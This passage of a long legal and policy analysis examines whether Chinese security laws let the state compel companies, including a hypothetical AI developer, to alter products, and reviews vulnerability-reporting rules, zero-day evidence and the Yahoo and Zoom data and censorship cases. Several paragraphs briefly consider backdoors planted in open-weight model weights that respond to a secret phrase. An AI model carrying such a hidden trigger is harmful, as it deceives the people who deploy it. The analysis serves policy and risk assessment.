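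| Counterterrorism Law, Art 18 | Police and state security organs: interfaces, decryption and other support from telecoms and internet firms | Must concern preventing or investigating terrorism | RMB 200,000–500,000, more if serious; managers up to RMB 500,000 and 15 days' detention | Review or lawsuit |

### Whether any of these laws authorises altering a product

None of these provisions expressly authorises an order to alter a product sold abroad. The Counterterrorism Law comes closest, because providing an interface can mean changing a product. If only the sender and recipient could read messages in Baita's app, Baita might have to redesign the app before it could decrypt anything for the police. But the law is written for a service that the company operates and officers can query. When a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own isolated computers, officers have no connection to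 use. A hidden behaviour in the weights is not an interface in any ordinary sense, and it doesn't decrypt anything.

The Counter-Espionage Law also gives officers some power over software. If they inspect a program under Article 25 and find something that endangers national security, they must order the company to correct it, and they can seize the program if the company refuses. Article 36 allows orders to fix loopholes, delete programs or suspend services when there is a risk of a cyberattack or of network content that involves espionage. Both articles are about removing a danger, so an officer who wanted to use them to get a backdoor would have to describe it as a repair. An officer could plausibly use them to make Baita stop its chatbot from revealing a state secret, even if that meant retraining the model.

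The drafting history of the Counterterrorism Law is also evidence against reading a backdoor power into general wording. Wei, Gong and colleagues (2016), lawyers who reviewed the final text, report that an earlier draft required technology providers to install "back doors" giving the Chinese authorities access to data. The legislature removed this requirement. Because the drafters spelled out this power when they wanted it, a company's lawyer could argue that "technical support" must mean something less. However, the legislature may have removed the requirement to quiet foreign critics while expecting the decryption duty to achieve much the same result.

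Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids providers of network products and services from installing malicious programs, and Article 62 sets fines for doing so of up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are exceptionally severe. Baita could cite this prohibition to an officer who asked for a backdoor, and it is a more direct objection than anything in the National Intelligence Law. But Chinese regulators would decide whether a feature the MSS had ordered was "malicious", and they are unlikely to fine a company for obeying the MSS.

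### The 2020 Homeland Security advisory

The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's 2020 *Data Security Business Advisory* makes a much stronger claim, warning businesses that Chinese laws may compel companies to hand over data and encryption keys and to install backdoors. It also warns of "bugdoors", backdoors that look like accidental flaws. The three laws it discusses in detail support different parts of the claim.

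The advisory bases its claim about backdoors on the National Intelligence Law, which it says may compel companies to create them "in equipment and software sold abroad". It quotes the duty to support intelligence work in Article 7 and the penalty for obstruction, neither of which mentions products. The department has therefore adopted the broad reading of "support" without arguing for it. Later, the advisory states without qualification that China "has the ability" under the law to direct companies to install backdoors covertly.

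The second law is the Data Security Law, which was still a draft when the department wrote about it. The department said companies would have to cooperate when the police or state security organs collected evidence, and Article 35 of the final law requires this. That supports the warning about data, but the article doesn't cover backdoors. The department also said the authorities would decide on penalties with no formal structure for appeal. The law has no appeal clause of its own, but a company can challenge a fine under China's general administrative law, although it may not get a fair hearing.

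The advisory is least reliable on the Cryptography Law. It says Article 31 allows the State Cryptography Administration to request complete access to commercial encryption systems, and that this gives the agency full access to decryption keys. But Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that Article 31 strictly prohibits officials from forcing companies to disclose source code and other proprietary information. The official translation, China Daily's *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), confirms this. Article 31 does provide for random inspections, and it's debatable whether its ban covers the MSS or decryption keys, but the article doesn't grant the access that the department describes. The Counterterrorism Law's decryption duty, which the advisory doesn't cite, would have been far better support for a warning about keys.

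The department is probably right if "may be used to compel" means only that officials could cite a statute to pressure a company that was afraid to refuse, but almost any security law could be used that way. If the phrase means that the cited articles authorise backdoors, the claim depends entirely on the disputed wording of the National Intelligence Law. A company deciding whether to store its data with a Chinese provider can still take the advisory seriously, because the data provisions do exist.

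### Published enforcement

A search found no published penalty against a technology firm for refusing a demand under these laws, but it did not systematically cover notices by local police, where small fines would be most likely to appear. Published penalties for neglecting security duties are easier to find. The Chinese news report *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026) describes a case in which an unnamed Beijing company was punished for taking too much data from its users. Its app recorded which other apps people installed and removed, and uploaded the records even when nobody was using it. The cyberspace regulator ordered the company to stop, and warned and fined it under the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

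The best-known raids carried out in the name of counter-espionage targeted consultancies. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. In July Beijing's statistics bureau fined Mintz about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for conducting statistical investigations for foreigners without approval. The authorities released the five employees in March 2025.

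In May 2023 Chinese state television showed state security officers raiding Capvision, a consultancy that connects investors with industry experts. The broadcast accused Capvision of neglecting its duty to guard against espionage and of taking on projects for foreign clients with close links to governments, armed forces and intelligence services. The raid took place before the revised Counter-Espionage Law came into effect on 1 July, so the law's new powers can't explain it.

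These cases are evidence of how the state treats companies it thinks are leaking information. The authorities were trying to stop Mintz and Capvision from telling foreigners about China. Nobody has shown that the authorities asked either company to change a product or spy on a client, so neither case belongs in a count of tampering or even of compelled assistance.

The Capvision and Mintz cases bear on what a company risks by refusing to assist. For companies that neglect their security duties, Article 56 of the revised Counter-Espionage Law provides for correction orders, meetings with managers and warnings, and for disciplinary action against responsible staff in serious cases, but not for fines on the company. Capvision was raided, and the raid was televised. Mintz's published fine came from a statistics bureau, and five of its employees spent two years in detention. A manager at Baita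 who judged the risk of refusing technical support by the maximum fine would badly underestimate what the state can do.

### Pressure outside the statutes

Officials can also press a company without relying on any duty to assist. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest up to then. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan.

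The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration announced a security review of Didi, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later the agency fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for breaking data and cybersecurity laws, and fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was about 16,000 times the maximum fine for refusing technical support under the Cybersecurity Law. The agency also accused Didi of ignoring regulators' explicit requirements and evading supervision.

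Neither Ant nor Didi is known to have refused a request from an intelligence agency. Regulators had conventional reasons to act against both, since Ant was a huge and lightly regulated lender and Didi held detailed records of where people travelled. The cases show how quickly officials can stop a share sale or take an app off the market without first getting a court ruling.

Foreign companies can lose business in a similar way. After the American chipmaker Micron reportedly failed a cybersecurity review in 2023, operators of critical infrastructure in China could no longer buy its products, according to the law firm Linklaters. An AI developer that runs a public chatbot in China is similarly vulnerable, because it needs regulators to allow the service.

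Individuals are at risk as well as companies. Bao Fan, a banker who had arranged deals for many of China's largest technology companies, disappeared in February 2023. His firm later said he was cooperating with an investigation by the authorities. Whatever the reason for the investigation, founders of AI companies will have noticed his disappearance.

The Communist Party can also reach companies through its own organisations inside them. Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for these organisations to operate, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three Party members work. A Party secretary at Baita could pass on an agency's wishes in conversation, without a written demand or any mention of a statute. That would meet the definition of compulsion if Baita expected to suffer for refusing. But most large Chinese companies have a Party organisation,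 so having one would not show that Baita was a greater risk than its competitors.

Some of this pressure could expose a secret project. If the MSS asked for a backdoor and Baita refused, a public campaign against the company would draw attention, and an angry founder might explain the real dispute to a foreign journalist. Officials could avoid this by fining Baita for something else, such as careless handling of personal data. Most large technology companies have probably done something that would justify an investigation. Outsiders would have little way of telling whether the fine was also a punishment for refusing the MSS.

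## How the vulnerability reporting rules work and what they have produced

The 2021 vulnerability rules require companies to give the state information about vulnerabilities by a fixed deadline, whether or not an official asks for it. Regulators can fine companies that refuse, so the reporting is compulsory. It is also routine, and the public evidence of it includes membership lists, database entries and one well-known punishment. By contrast, outsiders rarely see agencies use their powers under the security laws to ask companies for help.

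### One flaw's route through the rules

If Baita finds a flaw in its server software that would let an attacker take over a customer's machine, Article 7 of the vulnerability rules requires the company to verify the flaw immediately and assess how much harm it could do. Within two days, Baita must send MIIT's online platform the product's name, model and version, along with the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and reach. It must also repair the flaw promptly, warn users who need to install the repair, and give them technical support. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) reprints the rules in a machine translation.

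The article doesn't require exploit code, the program an attacker would use to take advantage of the flaw. A description of the flaw's technical characteristics could still save a skilled hacker much of the work of finding it.

MIIT's platform passes the report to the Ministry of Public Security's notification centre and to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency centre. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces where the data goes next. CNCERT/CC runs the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), which distributes data to partner organisations so that they can protect their customers. These partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau; Topsec, a military contractor that the paper connects to the hack of the American insurer Anthem; and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies how to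 carry out and defend against long-running intrusions.

Baita's report could therefore reach the MSS without any MSS officer contacting Baita. Cary and Del Rosso inferred this route from the rules, the database's charter and its lists of partners, but did not trace an actual report along it. They also could not determine which users of MIIT's platform can open which reports, because the platform admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number. Their work is good evidence that the MSS has a way to get the reports, but it doesn't show how many the Beijing office reads or whether it reads them before a fix exists.

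The reports could also leak. Security executive Katie Moussouris warned in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that a government collecting unpatched flaws creates a store of them that its adversaries could steal.

### Who has two days to report

Many accounts apply the deadline to everyone who finds a flaw. *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, says the rules require people to report "all discovered vulnerabilities" to MIIT within two days. Cary and Del Rosso are less consistent, writing that companies must report flaws even in products they merely use, but also that independent researchers are "not expressly required" to report to MIIT.

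The rules are narrower than either account suggests. The confusion may come from Article 2, which applies the rules as a whole to product providers, network operators and people who look for flaws. Later articles give each group different duties.

| Group | What the vulnerability rules say about reporting | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of network products, including software | Must report flaws in their products to MIIT within two days | 7 |
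| Network operators | Must verify and repair flaws in their own systems; no deadline for telling MIIT | 8 |
| Researchers and anyone else who finds a flaw | "Encouraged" to tell the provider and to report to state databases | 6 and 10 |
| Platforms that collect reports of flaws | Must register with MIIT | 10 |

The duty to report within two days falls on product providers. A machine translation alone is a weak basis for this distinction, but two other English sources agree with it. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) also names the "network product provider" as the party with these obligations. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, lists the two-day report as a legal obligation for providers only, and reporting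 as an encouraged activity for other organisations and individuals.

A researcher's discovery can still reach MIIT indirectly. If a freelance researcher tells Baita about a flaw in its software, Baita has two days to report it to MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso's conclusion that the result is "near total collection" of the flaws people discover in China is probably too strong, because it assumes that all providers comply and that the rules cover all of them. The rules apply to providers within China's territory, which Cary and Del Rosso take to include foreign companies that do business there. A researcher who finds a flaw in software from an organisation with no Chinese business can tell that organisation and nobody else, and the organisation would not have to report it to MIIT.

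Duan and Xie also describe the penalties. Regulators first order a provider to correct its failure and give it a warning. If it refuses, or if the failure has serious consequences, they can fine the company 50,000 to 500,000 yuan and the person in charge 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. These are the 2021 figures, and the legislature has since amended the Cybersecurity Law, on which they depend.

### What researchers may publish

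Security researchers in other countries also tend to keep a flaw private while the vendor prepares a fix. Google's researchers, for example, generally give a vendor ninety days and then publish even if there is no fix, which puts pressure on slow vendors. Article 9 of the vulnerability rules sets no such deadline. A researcher who thinks the public needs to know before a fix exists must negotiate with the vendor and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. The two ministries then assess the flaw and handle publication themselves.

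Article 9 also forbids researchers from exaggerating a flaw's dangers or publishing details of flaws in systems that operators are using. Researchers may not share an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the product's provider. A Chinese researcher can therefore report a Windows flaw to Microsoft, but apparently can't share it with a foreign security company that might help defend against it.

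The limit on exploit code is less clear. Cary and Del Rosso interpret it as a ban on publishing proof-of-concept code, which researchers use to show that a flaw is real and defenders use to test their systems. The translated article refers more narrowly to tools made specifically to exploit flaws in ways that endanger networks. A cautious researcher would probably avoid publishing either.

During "major national events", researchers need the Ministry of Public Security's consent to publish information about vulnerabilities. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the report of a US government inquiry, raises the concern that this vague clause could prolong the period in which the Chinese state knows about a flaw and defenders do not. The clause doesn't appear to stop researchers from reporting a flaw to whoever has to fix it.

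### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

Within four months of the rules taking effect, Alibaba Cloud received the best-known punishment for late reporting. In 2021 one of its engineers discovered a flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take control of a machine by getting it to record a specially written message. On 24 November the engineer reported the flaw by email to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. On 9 December the engineer warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese app WeChat, and Apache released a fix the next day. Alibaba told MIIT about the flaw on 13 December.

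On 22 December Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a threat-sharing partnership for six months because it had not reported the flaw promptly. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported in *Apache Log4j bug* that the ministry published no statement about its decision.

The two-day reporting deadline does not apply to every researcher who finds a flaw. Alibaba did not make Log4j, but the Cyber Safety Review Board interprets Article 7 of the vulnerability rules as requiring Alibaba to report the flaw in any of its own products that contained Log4j. That interpretation fits the text. If the deadline applied, Alibaba missed it by 17 days, which would explain the suspension. Under the same article, providers must also notify the supplier of a flawed component immediately, and Alibaba did so.

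MIIT may not have relied on the rules. Scott and colleagues cite an anonymous source who thought the basis was more likely a clause in Alibaba's contract for the threat-sharing platform, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported much the same. When the Board asked the Chinese government, an embassy official delivered a statement in which MIIT called Alibaba's discovery and its report to Apache "worthy of recognition". The statement did not mention a sanction, and the official would not take further questions.

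Under either explanation, Alibaba Cloud reportedly lost something because it was slow to inform the state, so the case is evidence of compulsion even if MIIT acted through a contract. The penalty was fairly mild, although the company may have lost some business without the ministry's endorsement. The case also shows that early compliance was limited, since one of China's largest technology companies told an American foundation about a critical flaw 19 days before it told its own regulator.

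The case provides little evidence about whether MIIT passes reports to hackers. The Board found no sign that anyone, including Chinese hackers, had exploited the flaw before it became public on 9 December, apart from one trace of its use on 1 and 2 December that looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's own code. But Alibaba did not report the flaw to MIIT until 13 December, when hackers everywhere already knew about it.

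### The MSS's own database

The MSS also collects flaws directly through its own database, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), which its 13th Bureau oversees. The vulnerability rules encourage but don't require people to report flaws to the CNNVD.

Much of its supply comes from security companies that join as "technical support units". Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 of these in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. They estimate that the companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and give the MSS at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical.

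These figures come from the membership requirements. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, including at least five critical ones. The two lower tiers have smaller quotas. The totals are the sum of every company's minimums and average about 13 vulnerabilities per company.

The totals are therefore reliable minimums only if every company meets its quota. CNNVD's public entries don't credit the companies, so outsiders can't check whether they do. Some companies may submit far more than required, others may fall short without losing their membership, and several may submit the same flaw.

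These 1,955 vulnerabilities also shouldn't be counted as compelled reports, because companies apply to join the programme. Recorded Future lists the benefits CNNVD offers contributors, including money, certificates, honorary titles and preferential access to government contracts. A quota that a company accepts in return for such benefits is closer to a term of business than to an order, although a security company that depends on government contracts may not feel free to leave. Most software makers never apply, so the quotas don't cover them.

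Some companies take part in both the mandatory and voluntary channels. Cary and Del Rosso found that 48 of the 103 companies they identified on the membership lists of MIIT's databases also contribute to CNNVD. These companies could carry what they learn in one system into the other, which gives the MSS a possible source beyond its Beijing office's access to CNVD.

### Whether the reports feed hacking

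The best statistical evidence that the MSS exploits what people report to it concerns CNNVD, a Chinese vulnerability database, and predates the 2021 rules. In October 2017 Recorded Future found that CNNVD generally published flaws faster than its American counterpart, but in November it reported that CNNVD was slower with some of the most serious ones. As Cary and Del Rosso summarise the research, the MSS probably gave these flaws to its hacking teams and published them only after someone else had made them public. CNNVD's monthly reports then disappeared from its website, and Recorded Future found in 2018 that someone had altered the database's data.

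Overwork, which might delay every publication, wouldn't explain why the delays affected the flaws most useful to hackers or why someone later changed the records. The research is strong circumstantial evidence, but it relies on publication dates to infer what happened inside the ministry, and it doesn't trace a flaw from a company's submission to an intrusion.

There is a link between one discovery and one hacking campaign, but it comes from a contest held before the vulnerability rules existed. Scott and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation by *MIT Technology Review* into an iPhone attack that won a prize at a Chinese hacking competition and that hackers then used against Uyghurs.

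The evidence about the rules' effects is mostly based on timing. In its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, Microsoft noted that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, and called the increase a "likely" result of the new reporting duty. Cary and Del Rosso think the increase fits the pattern they describe, but acknowledge that less than a year of data isn't enough to establish a trend. Hackers of all kinds have used more zero-days since 2021, so Chinese groups might have done so even without the rules.

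Later counts don't show a steady rise. Google attributed 12 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in 2023 and five in 2024. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the 90 zero-days it tracked in 2025, attributes at least 10 to Chinese groups. With numbers this small, one busy group could account for most of the change from year to year. Chinese groups have used more zero-days than any other state's hackers for nearly a decade, so their lead began well before the rules.

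Chinese hackers also have other ways to find flaws. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which hackers took intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code that could help them discover new flaws.

Recorded Future suggests that China used fewer zero-days after 2023 because it was saving them for a crisis. This is possible, and a competent intelligence service would probably keep some in reserve. But the annual totals can't be used to test whether the vulnerability reports feed hacking if a rise in zero-day use counts as evidence that they do and a fall counts as evidence of a growing stockpile.

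The SharePoint attacks of July 2025 raised similar suspicions about a different channel. Hackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, broke into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft saw the first attempts on 7 July, the day before it released its initial fixes. It had already described the flaws to members of its Active Protections Program, which, Cary and Del Rosso note, gives partners in many countries advance warning of important flaws. Some of those partners are Chinese security companies, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak.

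In August Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had stopped giving proof-of-concept code to partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. Those partners would instead get a general written description at the same time as the fix. Microsoft did not say whether it had found a leak. The timing is suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated a SharePoint attack at a contest in Berlin that May, and hackers may have found the flaws independently.

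Microsoft's new policy is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't quite match the text of the Chinese rules. A Chinese security company that receives details of a SharePoint flaw is not SharePoint's provider, so Article 7 of the vulnerability rules would not normally oblige it to tell MIIT. But if the company is also a CNNVD member, it has a quota to fill and a commercial reason to share what it knows, so Microsoft would face much the same risk if China repealed the reporting duty.

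Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with hacking missions would be negligent to ignore the CNVD reports available to them. That is a reasonable guess about how an intelligence service behaves, so some use of the reports is likely. But none of these studies identifies a specific flaw that a company reported under the 2021 rules and state hackers then exploited before it was fixed.

### Changes in what becomes public

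CNVD's section for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. The fall might mean that the state was holding reports back. Delay could explain some of it, since the rules forbid publishing a flaw before it is fixed. Cary and Del Rosso think delay can't explain all of it, because if MIIT had been telling manufacturers about the flaws, the manufacturers would have fixed them and CNVD would then have published them.

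One foreign manufacturer's experience supports this. The company was submitting flaws in its products to MIIT's database, but told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports of flaws others had found in them. Reports from China also fell sharply. This is a single anonymous company, but if others had the same experience, the system was collecting information that could have protected customers and failing to pass it on.

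Scott and colleagues looked at whom Apple, Microsoft, VMware and other software makers credited for finding flaws, before and after the rules. They found some effects on the supply of research, but these were smaller and less consistent than one might expect. Certain Chinese companies also reported far fewer flaws to foreign vendors after the United States put them on its trade blacklist, so a drop in reports from China isn't necessarily due to Chinese regulators.

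A more recent study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), examines what happened after Anthropic gave selected American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. Chinese companies, which were barred from the model, served as the main comparison group, so Mosk checked whether China had tightened its disclosure policy around the April 2026 launch. The vulnerability rules had not changed. After the launch, Chinese companies published more of their own flaws, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products.

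The rules have not kept flaws in Chinese companies' products secret. Between October 2025 and September 2026, 2,099 such flaws became public, and about 94 percent have an identifier in the main international catalogue. Many became public without the company's involvement. VulDB, an independent organisation, issued 44 percent of the identifiers on behalf of researchers.

Mosk's data begin when a flaw becomes public, so they can't show how long MIIT had known about it or who else had read the report. They also cover flaws in Chinese products, whereas fears about hacking are mainly about flaws that Chinese researchers find in foreign products. Publication could return to normal even if the MSS read every report first.

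### Reporting a flaw and altering a product

Based on Mosk's count, if Chinese providers reported every flaw that later became public, MIIT would receive about 40 reports a week on their products alone. Such reports should therefore be ordinary, and one from Baita should barely change the Ohio hospital's estimate of the risk of a backdoor.

The reporting duty shows that the Chinese state can impose a technical demand on a whole industry, with a deadline, a designated recipient for the reports and a fine for noncompliance. The state has published no comparable procedure for ordering companies to weaken their products. The lack of a published procedure is weak evidence that no such orders exist, because a state would publish a rule it wants thousands of companies to follow but has no reason to publish a secret order to one company.

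The rules also require the opposite of tampering, since Baita must repair a flaw and warn affected users, including the hospital if it runs Baita's server software. The danger is that, until the repair, officials know about a weakness that the hospital doesn't. Mandiant, an American security company, put the average time between report and fix at nine days in 2018 and 2019, mostly for American and other foreign products. Cary and Del Rosso found no equivalent figure for China.

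An officer who had read Baita's report might ask the company to delay fixing the flaw. Baita would not have to change anything, but its customers would keep running software it knew was unsafe. Delaying a fix would be much easier than adding a backdoor and harder to detect, because software makers are often slow to fix flaws anyway. Such a request would contradict Article 7 of the vulnerability rules, and Cary and Del Rosso report no example of one.

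Cary and Del Rosso describe a team at MIIT's database for mobile apps that helps companies repair flaws, apparently when the companies have taken too long to do so themselves. They think this could give the state more insight into how companies develop software than outsiders had realised. A team with access to a company's code could in principle add one flaw while removing another, but Cary and Del Rosso offer no evidence that this has happened.

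Early access to accidental flaws might make the MSS less interested in ordering deliberate ones. If the MSS can learn about weaknesses in popular software within days, it can break into some customers' systems without involving the maker, whose staff might refuse or disclose the request. This reasoning applies better to servers and routers than to open-weight models. A flaw in Baita's server software might let an intruder steal files from a connected machine, but it would not make every downloaded copy of the model respond to a secret phrase. Someone would have to alter the weights before release to do that, and the vulnerability rules do not empower MIIT or the MSS to order it.

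## Recorded demands for user data and censorship

The Chinese state receives vulnerability reports routinely, but its demands for user data and censorship usually concern particular people or topics. The public learns of these demands when a user goes on trial, a prosecutor brings charges or a company has to explain its actions. The evidence varies in quality, so each claim here gets one of three grades. A claim is "proved or admitted" if a court relied on it in a verdict or the company acknowledged it. It is "alleged under oath" if someone swore to it but no court has tested it. It is "inferred" if it rests on an unsworn statement or a deduction from other facts.

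The grades apply to individual claims, and one company's case can involve several claims. For example, Zoom has admitted closing certain meetings, but the evidence about which officials wanted them closed consists of sworn allegations.

### Yahoo and four Chinese prosecutions

In April 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used his Yahoo account to tell an American pro-democracy website that officials had ordered the media not to mention the coming anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A year later a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for giving state secrets to foreigners. CECC's *Yahoo Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence in Shi Tao*, a notice from a US congressional commission on China, quotes the verdict. The judges relied on customer information from Yahoo's Hong Kong company that linked the internet address Shi had used at 11:32 one evening to the telephone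 number and street address of the newspaper where he worked.

Reporters Without Borders, in a statement carried by IFEX, concluded from the verdict that Yahoo had given the details to the state security authorities. Yahoo argued that it had merely complied with local Chinese rules, according to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Yahoo! lawsuit*. The disclosure therefore counts as both proved by the verdict and admitted by Yahoo.

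In March 2007, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner dropped a complaint about the case because there was too little evidence that Yahoo had given China personal information, according to JURIST's *Hong Kong investigators drop case against Yahoo! for aiding reporter conviction* (2007). This doesn't necessarily contradict the verdict, because the details the judges quoted identified a newspaper office, not a person. Those details would still have helped investigators find the sender.

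It is harder to establish whether Yahoo acted under compulsion. Its defence implies that it had no choice, but Yahoo had an obvious reason to say so, since it was accused of helping to jail a journalist. None of these accounts describes a threat or an attempt by Yahoo to refuse.

Yahoo also supplied the contents of messages. In November 2003 a Beijing court sentenced Jiang Lijun to four years in prison for subversion. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Yahoo Accused of Helping China Arrest Another Dissident* (2006), the verdict cited a draft email from his account that Yahoo's Hong Kong unit had given the authorities.

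Wang Xiaoning received a ten-year prison sentence for inciting subversion after he emailed journals that called for a multi-party system. CDRinfo reports that the verdict cited Yahoo's Hong Kong company as the source of details about the email accounts he used. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Yahoo! lawsuit (re China)*, Wang and his wife sued Yahoo in California in April 2007, and Shi joined them that June. The translated verdict in the court file, Justia's *Xiaoning et al v. Yahoo! Inc, et al*, lists Wang's place of custody as Beijing's state security detention centre, which suggests that the MSS ran the investigation.

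The evidence about a fourth user, Li Zhi, is weaker. InternetNews' *Yahoo Accused of Releasing China User Data* reports that his lawyer told an appeal hearing in February 2004 that the sentence was based on data from Yahoo Hong Kong. That is an unsworn statement by one side, so the case counts as inferred.

Chinese courts are a poor check on the state, but the judges had no obvious reason to invent Yahoo's help. All four men were users in China, and their cases predate the National Intelligence Law by more than a decade. The cases support the Canadian paper's claim that the law mostly formalized what the agencies already did.

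When reporters asked about Li, a Yahoo spokesperson replied that the company "would not know the nature of an investigation". This may well have been true. An officer who asks which customer used an internet address doesn't have to say whether the suspect is a thief or a dissident, so employees can comply without knowing what the investigation is about. An engineer whom an officer asks to plant a backdoor in a model would have a much better idea of what they were helping to do.

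### Zoom

Zoom, an American company, employed hundreds of people in China, mostly in research and development. In December 2020 American prosecutors charged one of them, Julien Jin, with conspiring to disrupt online meetings that commemorated the 1989 massacre. The U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings* describes him as the company's main liaison with Chinese police and intelligence services. In 2023 prosecutors charged nine more people, including six police officers and two Cyberspace Administration officials. All ten remained at large and were presumed innocent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged with Directing Employee of a U.S. Telecommunications Company*.

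Most of the detail comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amended Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*, which FBI agent Joseph Hugdahl swore in April 2023 after reading the employees' emails and chats. It refers only to "Company-1", but Zoom publicly responded to the charges. The events described below are allegations made under oath, except where Zoom has confirmed them.

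The demands began in May 2018, when Cyberspace Administration officials asked Zoom's staff in Jiangsu province to end meetings held by a critic of the Communist Party who lived in New York. Staff moved the critic's meetings to a "quarantine zone", a server with known delays, hoping that the critic would give up on Zoom. They also feared that the Chinese government would otherwise flood Zoom's servers with traffic, as they believed it had done to a competitor. After officials visited the Suzhou office in June, Jin closed about 15 accounts belonging to American users he had linked to the critic. Despite these steps, the Cyberspace Administration told Zoom in July to correct its failings.

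A year later Jin told Zoom's chief executive that he had worked with the local MSS to block five accounts over commemorations of the massacre's 30th anniversary. All five had been set up in the United States.

### The 2019 shutdown

In September 2019 the authorities blocked Zoom in China for about ten weeks, as the company confirmed in *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020). According to Zoom, the government turned off the service without warning and then asked the company to confirm that it would follow Chinese law. The government wanted Zoom to name an in-house contact for police requests and to move data on users in China from the United States to a Chinese data centre. The chief executive met officials in China in October, Zoom submitted a plan to correct its failings, and the service returned on 17 November.

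Zoom's is the clearest case of compulsion in the record, because the company has acknowledged both the demand and the penalty. The authorities didn't need a fine or a detention, since multinational customers who could no longer reach their Chinese offices were pressing Zoom to restore service. The penalty was also much larger than any in the statutes on technical support, as Didi's was.

Zoom's plan included developing technology with a Chinese partner to analyse the content of meetings hosted in China, report illegal activity and shut down illegal meetings. Zoom says it never carried this out. According to the affidavit, Jin also told colleagues he would delete a phrase from the draft describing Zoom's monitoring as "global, not limited to China". The police had told him the document was not suitable for Americans to see. The chief executive disagreed and said the company's top lawyer and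 board would have to review it.

In April 2020 Jin told a colleague that Zoom also had to be able to end an illegal meeting, account or recording within one minute of a government demand. A firm might have to build new tools to meet such a requirement, but like the decryption duty in the Counterterrorism Law, it applies to a service the firm itself runs.

### The meetings of 2020

By the spring of 2020, Zoom's lawyers had started to cut off Chinese staff from data stored in the United States. Jin got around this by asking American colleagues for it. On 1 June one of them sent him the names, IP addresses and device details of everyone who had attended a commemoration the day before, including people in the United States, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Police in China had already detained one person who had recorded a video for the event, and they sent the parents of another participant a screenshot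 of their child in the meeting.

Jin wrote in April that the MSS preferred Zoom not to end its targets' meetings immediately. Hugdahl believes this was so that officers could watch. In May, Jin reported that the Shanghai state security bureau had sent people to Zoom and that the MSS wanted the company to sign a non-disclosure agreement. He explained that "whatever the MSS wants basically involves politics."

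On 3 June Jin asked American colleagues to shut down a commemoration hosted from the Washington area. Within a minute or two, Zoom received complaints that the host was inciting violence, and it ended the meeting. When the organisers restarted it under another American account, Zoom's chief legal officer told Jin that the company couldn't close a US-based account at the request of Chinese police.

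Zoom reversed its refusal in less than a day. On 4 June Jin asked it to act against another meeting, and the same lawyer, fearing a second shutdown in China, authorised a colleague to close the host's account. The organisers opened a new meeting, and Jin received fourteen complaints in about twenty minutes. They appeared to come from ten people but repeated the same spelling mistakes, and some included screenshots of participants whose profile pictures showed Islamic State flags. Zoom ended the new meeting too. Hugdahl concluded that Jin's alleged co-conspirators had put the flags in the profile pictures themselves.

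Zoom has admitted that it closed several meetings about Tiananmen, religion or politics, including some with hosts outside China, and that it closed some of the hosts' accounts. It also acknowledged that its staff may have given the Chinese government data on fewer than ten users outside China. Zoom blames Jin for evading its internal controls and has dismissed him.

### How much of this was compulsion

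On the day the case was announced, John Demers, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, spoke of the Communist Party's "coercive power" over companies with business in China. Seth DuCharme, the acting US attorney in Brooklyn, said Jin had committed crimes willingly. Both descriptions may be right. China backed its demand on Zoom with a shutdown, but Jin appears to have helped enthusiastically, proposing actions that no official is known to have specified. He suggested quarantining one meeting so that it would look "as if [Company-1] is having server issues".

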